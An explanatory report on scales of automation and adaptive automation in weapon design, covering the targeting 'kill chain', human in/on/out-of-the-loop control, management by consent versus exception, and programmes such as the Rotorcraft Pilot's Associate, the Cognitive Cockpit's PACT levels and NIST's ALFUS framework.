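# Levels of automation and adaptive automation in weapon system design

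## What is a level of automation, and what are the steps of a weapon engagement?

A level of automation is a step on an ordered scale that describes how much of a task a machine decides or does without a person. The scale runs from the person doing everything to the machine acting alone, with the work divided between them at the steps in between. Weapon designers, writers of military doctrine and arms negotiators have borrowed these scales to describe human control over the use of force. Military laboratories have also built systems that change the division of work during a mission, as the operator becomes more or less busy. Both the scales and these systems draw on a vocabulary that engineers and psychologists developed to describe people working with machines, and on the sequence of steps by which armed forces find a target and strike it.

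### Automation and its supervisors

Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. A level of automation describes how the task is divided between them. For example, the simplest car navigation system shows a map and leaves the driver to choose a route. A more advanced one lists three routes, or recommends one and waits for the driver to accept it. Some switch to a faster route on their own unless the driver presses "cancel" within a few seconds. At each successive level, the driver does less of the work of choosing a route. The best-known scale has ten levels.

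A level of automation describes a single task, so the same car can have different levels for different tasks. A driver whose navigation system picks every turn may still steer and brake by hand. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) call it meaningless to describe a machine as "autonomous" without naming the function. A landmine and a toaster both work by simple mechanical switches and need no person once someone has set them going, but they differ in risk because they perform different tasks.

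In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person directs and oversees it. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists the supervisor's roles, as set out by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in their usual order: planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. A driver using a navigation system, for example, enters a destination, rules out toll roads, watches the suggested turns, overrides a bad one and remembers that the system is unreliable near the harbour. How much the driver has to watch and correct depends on how good the planning and instructions were. Armed forces are interested in supervisory control because they want one operator to supervise several uncrewed vehicles, often on top of other duties.

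Two properties of the operator, workload and situation awareness, matter throughout the rest of this report. Workload is the demand a task places on an operator relative to that operator's capacity. Driving through a junction, for example, imposes a higher workload in rain with children shouting in the back than on an empty road. Situation awareness is the operator's perception and understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A driver with situation awareness sees brake lights, understands that they mean a queue, and expects to have to stop.

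Automation can reduce workload and situation awareness at the same time. Someone who has followed a navigation app for an hour may arrive rested but with little idea where they are, which matters a good deal if the app fails. Chen and colleagues list loss of situation awareness among the problems with automated vehicles, along with overreliance on the machine and declining manual skills.

### From search to strike

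An older edition of the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (the current one dates from 2026) divides dynamic targeting into six steps, informally called the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the regular plan, while targets known in good time go through a slower process called deliberate targeting. The wording of the steps goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The phrase became an unofficial slogan and later gained "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

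The doctrine's "target" step combines choosing what to strike with getting permission to strike it. Anyone interested in human control has reason to separate the two, which gives seven steps: searching, identifying, tracking, selecting, approving, releasing force and assessing the result. Strictly speaking, an engagement runs from identifying and selecting a target to applying force against it. Searching comes before the engagement and assessing comes after, but both affect it.

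Searching starts from guidance about which targets matter most and where to point the sensors. Identification confirms that a detected object is worth attacking and determines its position precisely enough to target it with a weapon. The sensors then track the target. If they lose it, the staff go back to identification and possibly to the search.

Selecting and approving involve many checks, and the US Air Force warns that this can be the lengthiest part of the sequence. The staff decide what effect they want and match the available weapons and aircraft to it. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians and property, and they consult the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, the directives on when and how forces may fight. Then they obtain approval. Before release, someone reconfirms that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator. Afterwards,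 sensors observe the target again so that the staff can assess whether the strike worked, and a quick look may lead to a recommendation to strike again.

Engagement authority is the power to decide to use force against a particular target. The person who holds it may not be the one at the controls. Under the doctrine, it belongs to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operator. Commanders may delegate it to an aircrew, along with criteria that the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. For some sensitive targets, it is held at a level above the joint force commander.

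In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone that detects a vehicle can complete the search and the identification at almost the same time, and a hurried staff works on several steps at once.

### A person or a machine at each step

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, Sari (2026) describes target selection as a series of filters that reduce a pool of candidates to a few. People can in principle delegate each activity to a machine, from detection to the last positive identification.

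The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that has protected warships since 1980. Without operator input during the engagement, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, automates a much smaller part of the process. Its software detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images, and human analysts then take over.

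Many weapons mix the two within one attack. Scharre and Horowitz describe a fighter pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the potential target, typically from radar data. The pilot weighs that identification against speed, altitude and the general situation, and decides whether to attack. The missile may then fly to a point in space, switch on its seeker and home in on whatever fits its parameters. It carries no data about the specific aircraft the pilot has in mind. The pilot controls what the missile hits through the tactics of the launch, which have to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it switches on.

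"Selecting" is the hardest of the seven steps to assign to a person or a machine. An operator might tell a weapon to find a certain kind of vehicle, and the weapon then finds one. Sari points out that selection could mean both acts, in which case the person and the machine share it, or only finding the particular vehicle, in which case the machine does it alone. The second reading leaves out a large human contribution, since the operator decided which kind of vehicle to look for.

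### Decisions made before launch

Much of that human contribution comes early. A weapon that finds its own targets compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target, such as a military vehicle's shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction. People set this profile in advance, along with the area in which the weapon may operate and how long it stays active.

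The operator of a loitering munition, for example, launches it into a general area, where it flies a search pattern until it detects something that fits its target profile, such as an enemy radar, and then dives into it. The operator has chosen a class of object and a region but does not know which radar the munition will hit. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), whoever activates such a weapon has to consider every strike it might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active, including foreseeable changes on the ground. That is feasible only if the limits are tight. A small area and a short period can therefore partly replace a person watching the screen, though neither helps if the profile also fits a civilian vehicle.

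Other decisions come even earlier. *The Human Element in Decisions About the Use of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), an infographic for the UN's disarmament research institute, places critical decisions at the strategic, operational and tactical levels and shows how they influence one another. NATO's governing council, for example, defines which sets of targets the military staff may develop. Other people may have ruled out most of the alternatives before an operator sees a proposed target.

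### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand for all this refers to a "loop" of decision and action. Scharre and Horowitz apply it to selecting and engaging specific targets:

- With a human **in the loop**, a person has decided on the individual target or specific group of targets, and the machine helps to hit it.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can halt it.
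- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and engages targets and nobody is able to monitor it and step in.

The labels describe who chooses the target, so a homing missile counts as "in the loop" even if nobody can recall it after launch. Broadly, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Weapons with a human on or out of the loop fit this description, although governments dispute the exact threshold.

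By 2015 at least 30 countries had, or were developing, defences with a human on the loop, mostly against incoming missiles and rockets that leave no time for a separate decision on each shot. Supervision is less effective when the operator has so little time to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to stop the system from continuing. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons today have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, with mines as the long-standing and notorious exception.

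Designers of cockpits and control stations use two terms for the approval step. Under management by consent, the machine acts only if the operator approves its proposed action. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. These terms correspond to having the operator in the loop and on the loop, respectively, for that action, but they are more exact because they specify what happens when the operator does nothing.

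In a survey of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter (1998), which Chen and colleagues report, most pilots preferred consent in normal conditions because it gave them more control. They preferred exception when they were short of time or had a heavy workload, and when the task was highly complex or of low criticality. These preferences conflict when an engagement is both urgent and grave.

Adaptive automation changes its own level or scope during a mission in response to a trigger, such as a measured rise in the operator's workload. With adaptable automation, the operator makes the change.

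### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical engagement, an operator at a ground station supervises an uncrewed aircraft that carries one missile. Before take-off, a commander and her staff wrote the target profile for a truck-mounted air-defence radar, which the software recognises by its shape and radio emissions. They drew a search area 20 kilometres on each side, excluded a strip around the only village in it, and set a time limit of 90 minutes. The commander delegated engagement authority to the operator, and the aircraft works under management by consent.

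| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Aircraft | It flies a pattern over the area and picks up a radar emission. |
| Identifying | Aircraft, then operator | The software matches a parked truck to the profile with a score of 90 per cent. The operator studies the video. |
| Tracking | Aircraft | The camera follows the truck as it pulls onto a road. |
| Selecting | Aircraft | The software ranks the truck above another candidate and proposes it. |
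| Approving | Operator | She checks the surroundings and presses "approve". |
| Releasing force | Aircraft | It manoeuvres into range and fires. |
| Assessing | Operator | She looks at the wreck on the video and reports the result. |

The aircraft carries out most of the steps here, but the operator is in the loop because it does not attack until she presses the button. If the same aircraft worked under management by exception with a 20-second countdown, the approval step would change. Her part in the identification would also change, even though that step stays the same on paper, because she would have only 20 seconds to look at the video instead of as long as the truck stays in view. If the radio link fails and the aircraft's instructions allow it to carry on, she is out of the loop, although the commander's profile, area and time limit still apply.

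Suppose, finally, that the operator supervises two such aircraft, both under management by consent, and that both propose a target in the same minute. While she attends to one, the software detects that her workload is rising and moves the other to management by exception to reduce it. The second aircraft then starts a countdown and will attack its target, a truck she has not yet looked at, unless she vetoes the attack before the countdown ends.

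## How do the main automation scales work?

The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from underwater engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a remote operator could control an undersea vehicle, with its sensors and mechanical arms, to search for and recover objects. Such a vehicle is a teleoperator, a machine that lets a person work in a place too remote or dangerous to enter.

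### Ten ways to divide a decision

By the 1970s commercial divers were reaching their depth limits, and those in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Remotely controlled vehicles could do some of the work, but their arms were slower and clumsier than human hands, and their cameras showed little in murky water. Many of the jobs varied too much for a fixed program, and nobody could yet build a robot that could handle an unfamiliar job alone. Engineers therefore looked for ways to have a computer help the operator, who would still do the planning and make the higher-level decisions.

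One system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let an operator teach a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and entered commands to grip, turn by 180 degrees and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, so the gripper let go, returned and turned again. If the force was lower, the program stopped. The operator decided that the nut should come off, and the computer determined when it was off. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

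Sheridan and Verplank's scale sets out the possible divisions of a single decision between a person and a computer:

| Level | What the machine does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person has decided | The whole decision |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Works out options and suggests one | Choosing, with or without the suggestion |
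| 4 | Picks one action | Doing it or not doing it |
| 5 | Picks an action and carries it out once the person agrees | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Picks an action, announces it and carries it out unless stopped | Stopping it in time |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports it | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports it on request | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports it if the software judges that the person should know | Reading whatever arrives |
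| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the machine only advises, and nothing happens unless the operator acts. Level 5 is management by consent, in which the machine acts only if the operator approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. From level 7 upwards the operator cannot approve or veto the action, and levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator learns about it afterwards.

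Later writers have reworded the scale many times. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, has a version for air traffic control in which the computer suggests many ways to do a task at level 2, ranks them by priority at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. The change at level 6 matters more for weapons. In the 1978 version, the person learns of the action in plenty of time to stop it, but in the air traffic version the person has only a restricted time to veto it. A 20-second countdown to a missile launch fits the later wording better.

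The ten levels mostly cover the choice of an action. They cover little about who gathered the information behind that choice or how a person and a computer work together. The two can share a task by working on it at the same time, as when an operator steers a robotic arm while the computer holds the grip steady. They can also trade the task, with the computer working alone until the operator takes it back.

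### Endsley and Kaber's four functions

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) presents a taxonomy based on four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The taxonomy specifies whether the person, the machine or both perform each function, and it was intended to fit many kinds of mental and manual work. Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine. More recent work had proposed intermediate levels to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on and could take over if the automation failed.

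| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
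| 7. Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Batch processing resembles the speed, heading and altitude modes of an airliner's autopilot. The pilot decides on a heading, for example, and the aircraft turns to it. "Supervisory control" has a narrower meaning here than in Sheridan's work. It refers only to the level at which the machine does everything except part of the monitoring and the person intervenes if necessary.

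The taxonomy distinguishes two levels of automation that an "approve" button can make look alike. In blended decision making, the machine picks an option, and the operator can accept it, choose another or add her own. In a rigid system, she makes the choice, but only from the machine's list. If that list contains two targets and she cannot add a third or propose not attacking, she has less influence than her formal power to choose suggests.

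Three possible assignments for each of four functions give 81 combinations, of which Endsley and Kaber named ten. The order of their levels is debatable because some steps up the scale automate one function more and another less. From level 6 to level 7, the machine takes over all of the generating, but the person regains sole charge of selecting. From level 3 to level 4, the machine takes on some of the generating, but the person gains a part in implementing. Whether level 7 is more automated than level 6 therefore depends on how one weights the functions.

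### A level for each of four stages

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) let the level of automation differ between stages of a task instead of describing a whole system with one level. They took the stages from a deliberately simple account of how people process information, in which a person takes in information, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. A machine can help with any of these stages or take it over.

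The first stage is acquiring information. At a low level of automation, a machine moves a sensor through a fixed scanning pattern. At a middle level, it sorts the incoming data or highlights some of it, and at a high level, it filters out data that doesn't meet certain criteria. If the software highlights the wrong vehicle, an operator can notice the mistake because the other vehicles are still on the screen, but she cannot notice a vehicle that the filter has removed.

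Analysing information means drawing inferences from it. A fairly simple aid projects an aircraft's present course to show where it will be in a few minutes. More advanced software combines several measurements into a single value, such as the score of 90 per cent for the truck in the hypothetical engagement.

Parasuraman and colleagues use a reworded version of the ten-level scale for action selection, the stage of choosing among alternatives. Carrying out the action is a separate stage, which they illustrate with a photocopier. Its user can sort the pages by hand or have the machine sort, collate and staple them. The user has already decided what to copy, so more automation at this stage changes only who handles the pages.

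In the four-stage model, a designer can automate the search heavily and the decision lightly, but mixing levels may make the system harder to follow. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report that people supervising several simulated drones completed two successive tasks faster when both had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Those experiments varied the levels across tasks, not across the stages of one task, so they suggest but do not show that mixing levels between stages causes similar problems.

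### From the model to a design

Parasuraman and colleagues also set out a procedure for choosing the levels. The designer decides which functions are candidates for automation, sorts them into the four stages and proposes a range of levels for each stage. She then examines what those levels would do to the operator. These consequences for human performance are the primary criteria, and the model names four of them:

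- Workload should fall, although automation that is awkward to set up or switch on can raise it.
- Situation awareness can suffer, because people are less likely to notice a change that someone or something else has made.
- Complacency is a failure to monitor the automation closely enough. It is a particular danger with a machine that is nearly always right, especially when the operator has other work to do.
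- Skill declines if the operator no longer practises the task.

Suppose experiments show that level 4 benefits both the operator and the overall system compared with manual work, but that results get worse above level 6. The designer's provisional range for that stage is then 4 to 6. Next she applies the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Ease of integration with other equipment, running costs and legal liability can also matter. If the software makes frequent mistakes, she may lower the upper limit to 5 and reassess how the new range affects workload and situation awareness. She repeats the cycle until she has a final range, and does the same for the other stages.

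A designer who started with what the technology can do, or what it saves, would tend to automate as much as possible and leave the operator with the rest. The criteria start with the operator to make that harder to justify. The procedure depends on good evidence, however, and for a new weapon there may be no experiments that show where performance begins to fall.

Reliability matters in the early stages as well as in the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues accept a high level of automated analysis even when it is imperfect, provided the operator can still see the raw data and knows roughly how unreliable the analysis is. An operator who sees both the truck's score and the video meets the first condition. To meet the second, she must also know how often a vehicle with a score of 90 per cent turns out to be something else.

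### The advice on high-risk decisions

Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. An error with a cost of 10 units that happens once in 100 decisions has a risk of 0.1 (10 × 0.01), and so does an error with a cost of 10,000 units that happens once in 100,000 decisions. Treating the two as equal is hard to accept if the rare error kills someone, and to use the formula a designer must assign a numerical cost to that death.

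Low-risk decisions are good candidates for a high level of automation, since an operator who had to approve every one would have no time for anything else. Parasuraman and colleagues are much more cautious about high-risk decisions. In air traffic control, their main example, the computer should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is level 4. If designers automate a risky decision more heavily than that, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a low level of automation at the next stage, so that a person still has to carry out the action and has a last chance to catch an error before doing so.

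The scales allow exceptions when a person could not respond in time. If instruments detect certain serious faults in a nuclear reactor, control rods automatically drop into the core and shut it down. A similar argument can be made for the Phalanx gun when a ship is under missile attack. But an unnecessary reactor shutdown loses money and electricity, while an unnecessary burst of gunfire can bring down a friendly aircraft. Lack of time explains why a person cannot make the decision, but it doesn't reduce the harm caused by the machine's errors.

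### One engagement, four values

In the previous section's hypothetical engagement, an uncrewed aircraft finds a truck-mounted radar and attacks it with the operator's approval. Each stage of that engagement can have its own level of automation. The published ten-step scale describes only the selection of an action, so the values below for the other three stages are rough judgements on a scale from 1 (manual) to 10 (fully automatic).

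| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The aircraft flies the search pattern, points its own sensors and shows the operator what they pick up. | 8 |
| Analysing information | Software compares the truck with the target profile and produces a score. The operator can still study the video. | 6 |
| Selecting an action | Software proposes the truck, and the aircraft attacks only if the operator approves. | 5 |
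| Carrying out the action | The aircraft manoeuvres into range and fires. | 9 |

This design's level at the third stage is one above the maximum advised for high-risk decisions. The level of 9 at the fourth stage makes this worse, because the operator has no chance to catch a mistake after pressing "approve". A designer could lower that level by requiring her to release the missile herself when the aircraft is in range and the truck is back on her screen.

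Suppose a procurement form has room for only one number. The average of the four values is (8 + 6 + 5 + 9) ÷ 4 = 7. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, level 7 is a machine that does the whole job and reports it afterwards, so the form would describe an aircraft that fires without permission, which this one cannot do. If the designer replaces approval with a 20-second countdown, the third value rises from 5 to 6 and the average to 7.25, which still rounds to 7. The form would therefore not show the change from consent to exception, which is probably the most important change anybody could make to this aircraft short of removing the operator.

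Other ways of reducing the values to a single number also lose information. Using the highest value, 9, again hides the need for approval. Using the value for selecting an action, 5, shows that need but hides the machine's part in finding the truck and judging what it was. A system in which the operator searched the area with her own camera and recognised the radar herself would also score 5, but her approval would mean more because she would have seen more of the evidence.

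### Order without distance

All these scales are ordinal, meaning that their numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distances between them. In Sheridan and Verplank's scale, for example, the machine adds a suggestion at level 3, while at level 6 it stops waiting for the operator's approval and acts unless the operator objects. Nothing in the scale indicates that the step from level 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6.

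Averages require distances, and they can give any answer one likes when the distances are arbitrary. Compare the aircraft above, with levels 8, 6, 5 and 9, with a second one whose levels are 5, 5, 9 and 9. In the second, operator and machine share the search and the analysis about equally, but the machine then attacks without asking and reports only if its software judges that the operator should know. Both average 7. Since only the order of the labels means anything, one may replace them with any other numbers in the same order:

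- If every label above 5 goes up by 10, the first aircraft averages 14.5 and the second 12, so the first appears more automated.
- If only labels 9 and 10 go up by 10, the first averages 9.5 and the second 12, so the second appears more automated.

Neither relabelling is wrong, and the scale offers no way of choosing between them.

Researchers who need a single measure sometimes use the degree of automation, which increases with the level of automation and with automation of later stages. Slides on the NASA website describe the level at each stage as the amount of human mental and physical work that the automation replaces. The degree clearly ranks two systems if one is at least as automated as the other at every stage. It does not specify how many extra levels of analysis equal one extra level of decision making, so someone would have to choose the weights to compare the two aircraft above.

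The same difficulty arises in newer schemes. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) grade the risk of AI agents, programs that plan and act with some independence, and trace graduated scales of autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank. They score up to twelve properties of an agent from 1 to 3 and average the scores, but a single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. This rule relies only on the order of the scores, and it prevents the average from hiding one serious danger among several mild ones. A comparable rule for weapons might set a separate limit at each stage instead of averaging.

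None of the scales' inventors claimed to have made a measuring instrument. Sheridan and Verplank were reviewing ways to control undersea machines. Endsley and Kaber proposed their taxonomy for a wide range of tasks and tested it in a simulated control task, measuring performance, situation awareness and workload. Parasuraman and colleagues claimed the most, saying that their model gives designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but they also expected a range of levels to be acceptable and left much to be decided by evidence on human performance. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Kaber later noted the objection that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems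 behave.

Sheridan continued to treat the choice of level as an unsolved problem. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan wrote a report on network-centric warfare, the idea that forces fight better when they share information over a network. They identified ten supervisory control problems that could seriously affect operators, including finding appropriate levels of automation.

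## How did weapon designers put the scales to use?

Military engineers have used levels of automation in two ways. Cockpit designers assigned a level to each task to define what the pilot would still do and what the computer could do without the pilot's approval. Research laboratories graded whole vehicles to compare machines and measure progress. A vehicle can receive a high grade even if a person approves every shot it fires, so laboratory grades and cockpit levels mean different things for a weapon.

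### An associate in the cockpit

The US Air Force's Pilot's Associate programmes were among the first attempts to build a large cockpit system that adapts to what its pilot is doing. The US Army extended the work to helicopters with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year research contract worth $80 million. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes it as the Army's largest research and development commitment at the time. An "associate" can do roughly the same range of work as a human expert. It takes the initiative when necessary but generally follows the crew's lead.

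The software used the mission plan, the sensors and the pilots' own actions to keep a running list of the tasks that the crew was performing or would soon perform. The sensors could not detect small-arms fire, for example, but if a pilot began to manoeuvre evasively and swing his weapons round, the software could infer that the helicopter was in contact with an enemy. Four small buttons on each pilot's panel displayed the software's estimate of the situation and the most important tasks. A pilot who disagreed with the estimate could press the buttons to correct it.

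For each upcoming task, the software then chose who should do it, but only from divisions of work that the crew had approved in advance. For a spot report, a short message about a threat, the pilots might allow three:

- The copilot does it alone.
- The software prepares it and the copilot approves it.
- The software does it without approval.

The pilots could also mark one of these as strongly preferred, and the software weighed that preference against benefits such as a lower workload. The software might therefore send a report during a busy moment even if the crew preferred to approve reports itself, but only if the crew had permitted this before take-off. Miller accepts that designers may sometimes give up some of the operator's autonomy for a faster reaction.

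In Miller's example of an attack, the software infers that the crew means to engage, brings up the weapons page on the copilot's display, and recommends a combat position, which it scores on nine criteria. It automates much of the analysis around the shot, and this can influence the shot considerably even when a pilot pulls the trigger.

Four crews of two tried the system in February and March 1998 in Boeing's simulator in Mesa, Arizona. They had realistic objectives and chose their own tactics. Miller reports what the pilots thought of the software, because analysts were still working through the performance data. *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation* (Heers and Casper, 1998) describes a simulation for the same programme in which four crews flew four scenarios with two sets of equipment and rated their workload and situation awareness after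 each run. The advanced set had additional equipment and longer-range sensors, so a difference in the ratings could not be attributed to task sharing alone. Trials of this kind can show whether crews will tolerate an associate, but they are a weak test of whether it helps them fight.

### Six levels for a fast jet

The UK Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year project at Farnborough, drew on lessons from the Army's helicopter programme and numbered its levels of automation. The project grew out of a safety problem with fast jets, whose pilots can black out in tight turns or lose track of which way is up. Engineers had proposed a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered, but Taylor, Brown and Dickson report in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, an April 2002 symposium paper, that the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".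 The project therefore looked for a way to let pilots hand over tasks while remaining in charge.

The result was PACT, short for pilot authorisation and control of tasks. It has six levels:

| Level | Name | What the computer does | What happens if the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | At call | Advises if asked | Nothing |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | The advice appears, but nobody acts on it |
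| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | The offer lapses |
| 4 | Direct support | Advises, and acts unless the pilot revokes it | The computer acts |
| 5 | Automatic | Acts, though the pilot can interrupt | The computer acts |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception, so they correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. The designers named levels 1 to 4 after army terms for kinds of military support, such as "in support", because they expected service users to grasp them quickly. They kept the number of levels low for the same reason.

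### A contract for each task

Before a flight, the pilot gave each task in the mission plan a default level of automation. Taylor and colleagues call the result a contract, a term they borrowed from aircrews in air defence. The pilot delegated the work of performing a task but kept authority over it.

A contract could also contain contingencies, which set out the other levels a task might move to and what would trigger the move. In one example, the default for chaff, the material an aircraft releases to confuse radar, was level 5, so the computer would release it automatically. If less than 30 per cent of the supply remained, the level could fall to 4, 2 or 0. A display listed each pending task with its default and permitted alternatives, and the pilot could look up the conditions for switching to them.

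Levels could be set during planning before the flight. The pilot could also set standing preferences, change a level in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the controls, or let the system change it under rules agreed beforehand. For automatic changes, one program assessed the aircraft's situation, another estimated the pilot's state from signals such as heart activity, brain activity and gaze, and a third managed the tasks and their levels.

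Taylor and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a fictional jet that is flying home from an attack on an airfield. A receiver picks up the radar of a surface-to-air missile battery, and the computer, nicknamed ODIN, plans five countermeasures:

- **Jamming the radar (level 3).** The computer offers to jam and does so once the pilot accepts.
- **Turning across the radar's beam (level 2).** The computer cues the turn and the pilot flies it.
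- **Releasing chaff (level 5, falling to 4).** The supply is below 30 per cent, so the computer announces the release and goes ahead unless the pilot rejects it.
- **Launching a decoy (level 3).** The computer again needs the pilot's authorisation.
- **Ending the jamming (level 5).** The computer does this automatically.

If the pilot does not respond, the jammer stays off but the computer releases the chaff. He has only seconds to deal with both, and he must remember which rule applies to which. The cockpit messages hint at the difference by calling the jammer an "option" and saying that the computer is "about to chaff".

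The chaff system then fails, and the pilot looks down to restart it. The computer detects from his gaze that he is ignoring an incoming missile and repeats a spoken warning until he acknowledges it. It also starts an automatic evasive turn, which he interrupts with his own manoeuvre five seconds before impact.

When a second missile explodes close to the jet, the jet loses fuel and the computer infers that the pilot is under stress. Following rules the pilot agreed to during planning, it raises the automation level for electronic countermeasures and flares from 3 to 4. It lowers the level for missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because fuel is short. The pilot can query or override any change.

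Moving the flares from consent to exception makes sense because releasing a flare too late may lead to the loss of the aircraft, while releasing one unnecessarily does little harm. Applying the same rule to an attack would start a countdown like the one the overloaded operator of two aircraft faced in the earlier example. PACT would not prevent a designer from writing such a contract, since its levels don't account for how serious a task is.

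The Cognitive Cockpit team demonstrated the system to the Ministry of Defence on 23 March 2001. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a test pilot, repeatedly flew the main sequence of events successfully. The designers had made the mission too hard for an unaided pilot, but Taylor and colleagues report no comparison with unaided pilots. The demonstration therefore shows that the scheme can work for one expert, but not how much it helps. The final part of the scenario, in which the pilot becomes disoriented, was a proposal. The team had also modelled the knowledge needed for the attack phase, but the decision support it built and demonstrated covered only defensive measures and route changes.

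A later American project did include weapons. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) defined several levels for each of four tasks of a drone operator: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. An operator could use a high level for planning routes and a low one for firing. The project produced a test bed for comparing ways of changing the levels, not a design for a weapon in service.

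### Grades for whole vehicles

The laboratories that built uncrewed aircraft wanted to know how autonomous each machine was. In 2002 Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented the lab's autonomous control levels, which run from 0 to 10. He distinguished an automatic system, such as an autopilot that carries out a plan exactly as programmed, from an autonomous one, which can decide to act without outside influence.

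Baker and Phillips (2025) review Clough's scale and many others in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*. They report that Clough's levels 0 to 5 describe a single aircraft and levels 6 to 10 describe groups. The lower levels grade what the aircraft perceives, how it analyses and decides, and how it communicates and cooperates. The upper levels grade the four parts of a military decision cycle: observing, orienting, deciding and acting.

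Clough's scale gives higher ranks for abilities that have little to do with permission to attack. A group of unarmed reconnaissance drones that divide a search among themselves could outrank a single armed drone that picks its own targets. That ranking is reasonable for a research manager choosing which abilities to develop next, but it doesn't help a commander who wants to know whether a person will approve each strike.

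Other parts of the US government, including the Army Science Board, an advisory body, had their own scales. Agencies that wrote requirements for uncrewed vehicles needed common definitions, and testers needed a basis for measuring performance. To meet these needs, an ad hoc working group produced *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published. Bruemmer, Ferlis and colleagues, who wrote one volume, came from NIST, an Energy Department laboratory, the Federal Highway Administration, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. Clough also contributed.

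Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, present the models behind the levels. ALFUS has three axes:

- Mission complexity is how demanding the machine's job is.
- Environmental complexity is how difficult its surroundings are.
- Human independence is how little help it needs from people.

A robot that patrols an empty, level warehouse all night without help scores higher on human independence than one that searches a collapsed building while an operator corrects it every few minutes. The search robot scores higher on the other two axes. A scale that counted only human involvement would rank the warehouse robot higher, although most engineers would find the search robot harder to build.

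Both robots fall far short of the top of the scale. According to NIST's summary of the framework, a machine at that level must produce the most detailed map the mission requires and infer fine detail from coarse data. It must also adapt to extreme terrain, weather and obstacles, and work without a communication link to its operator.

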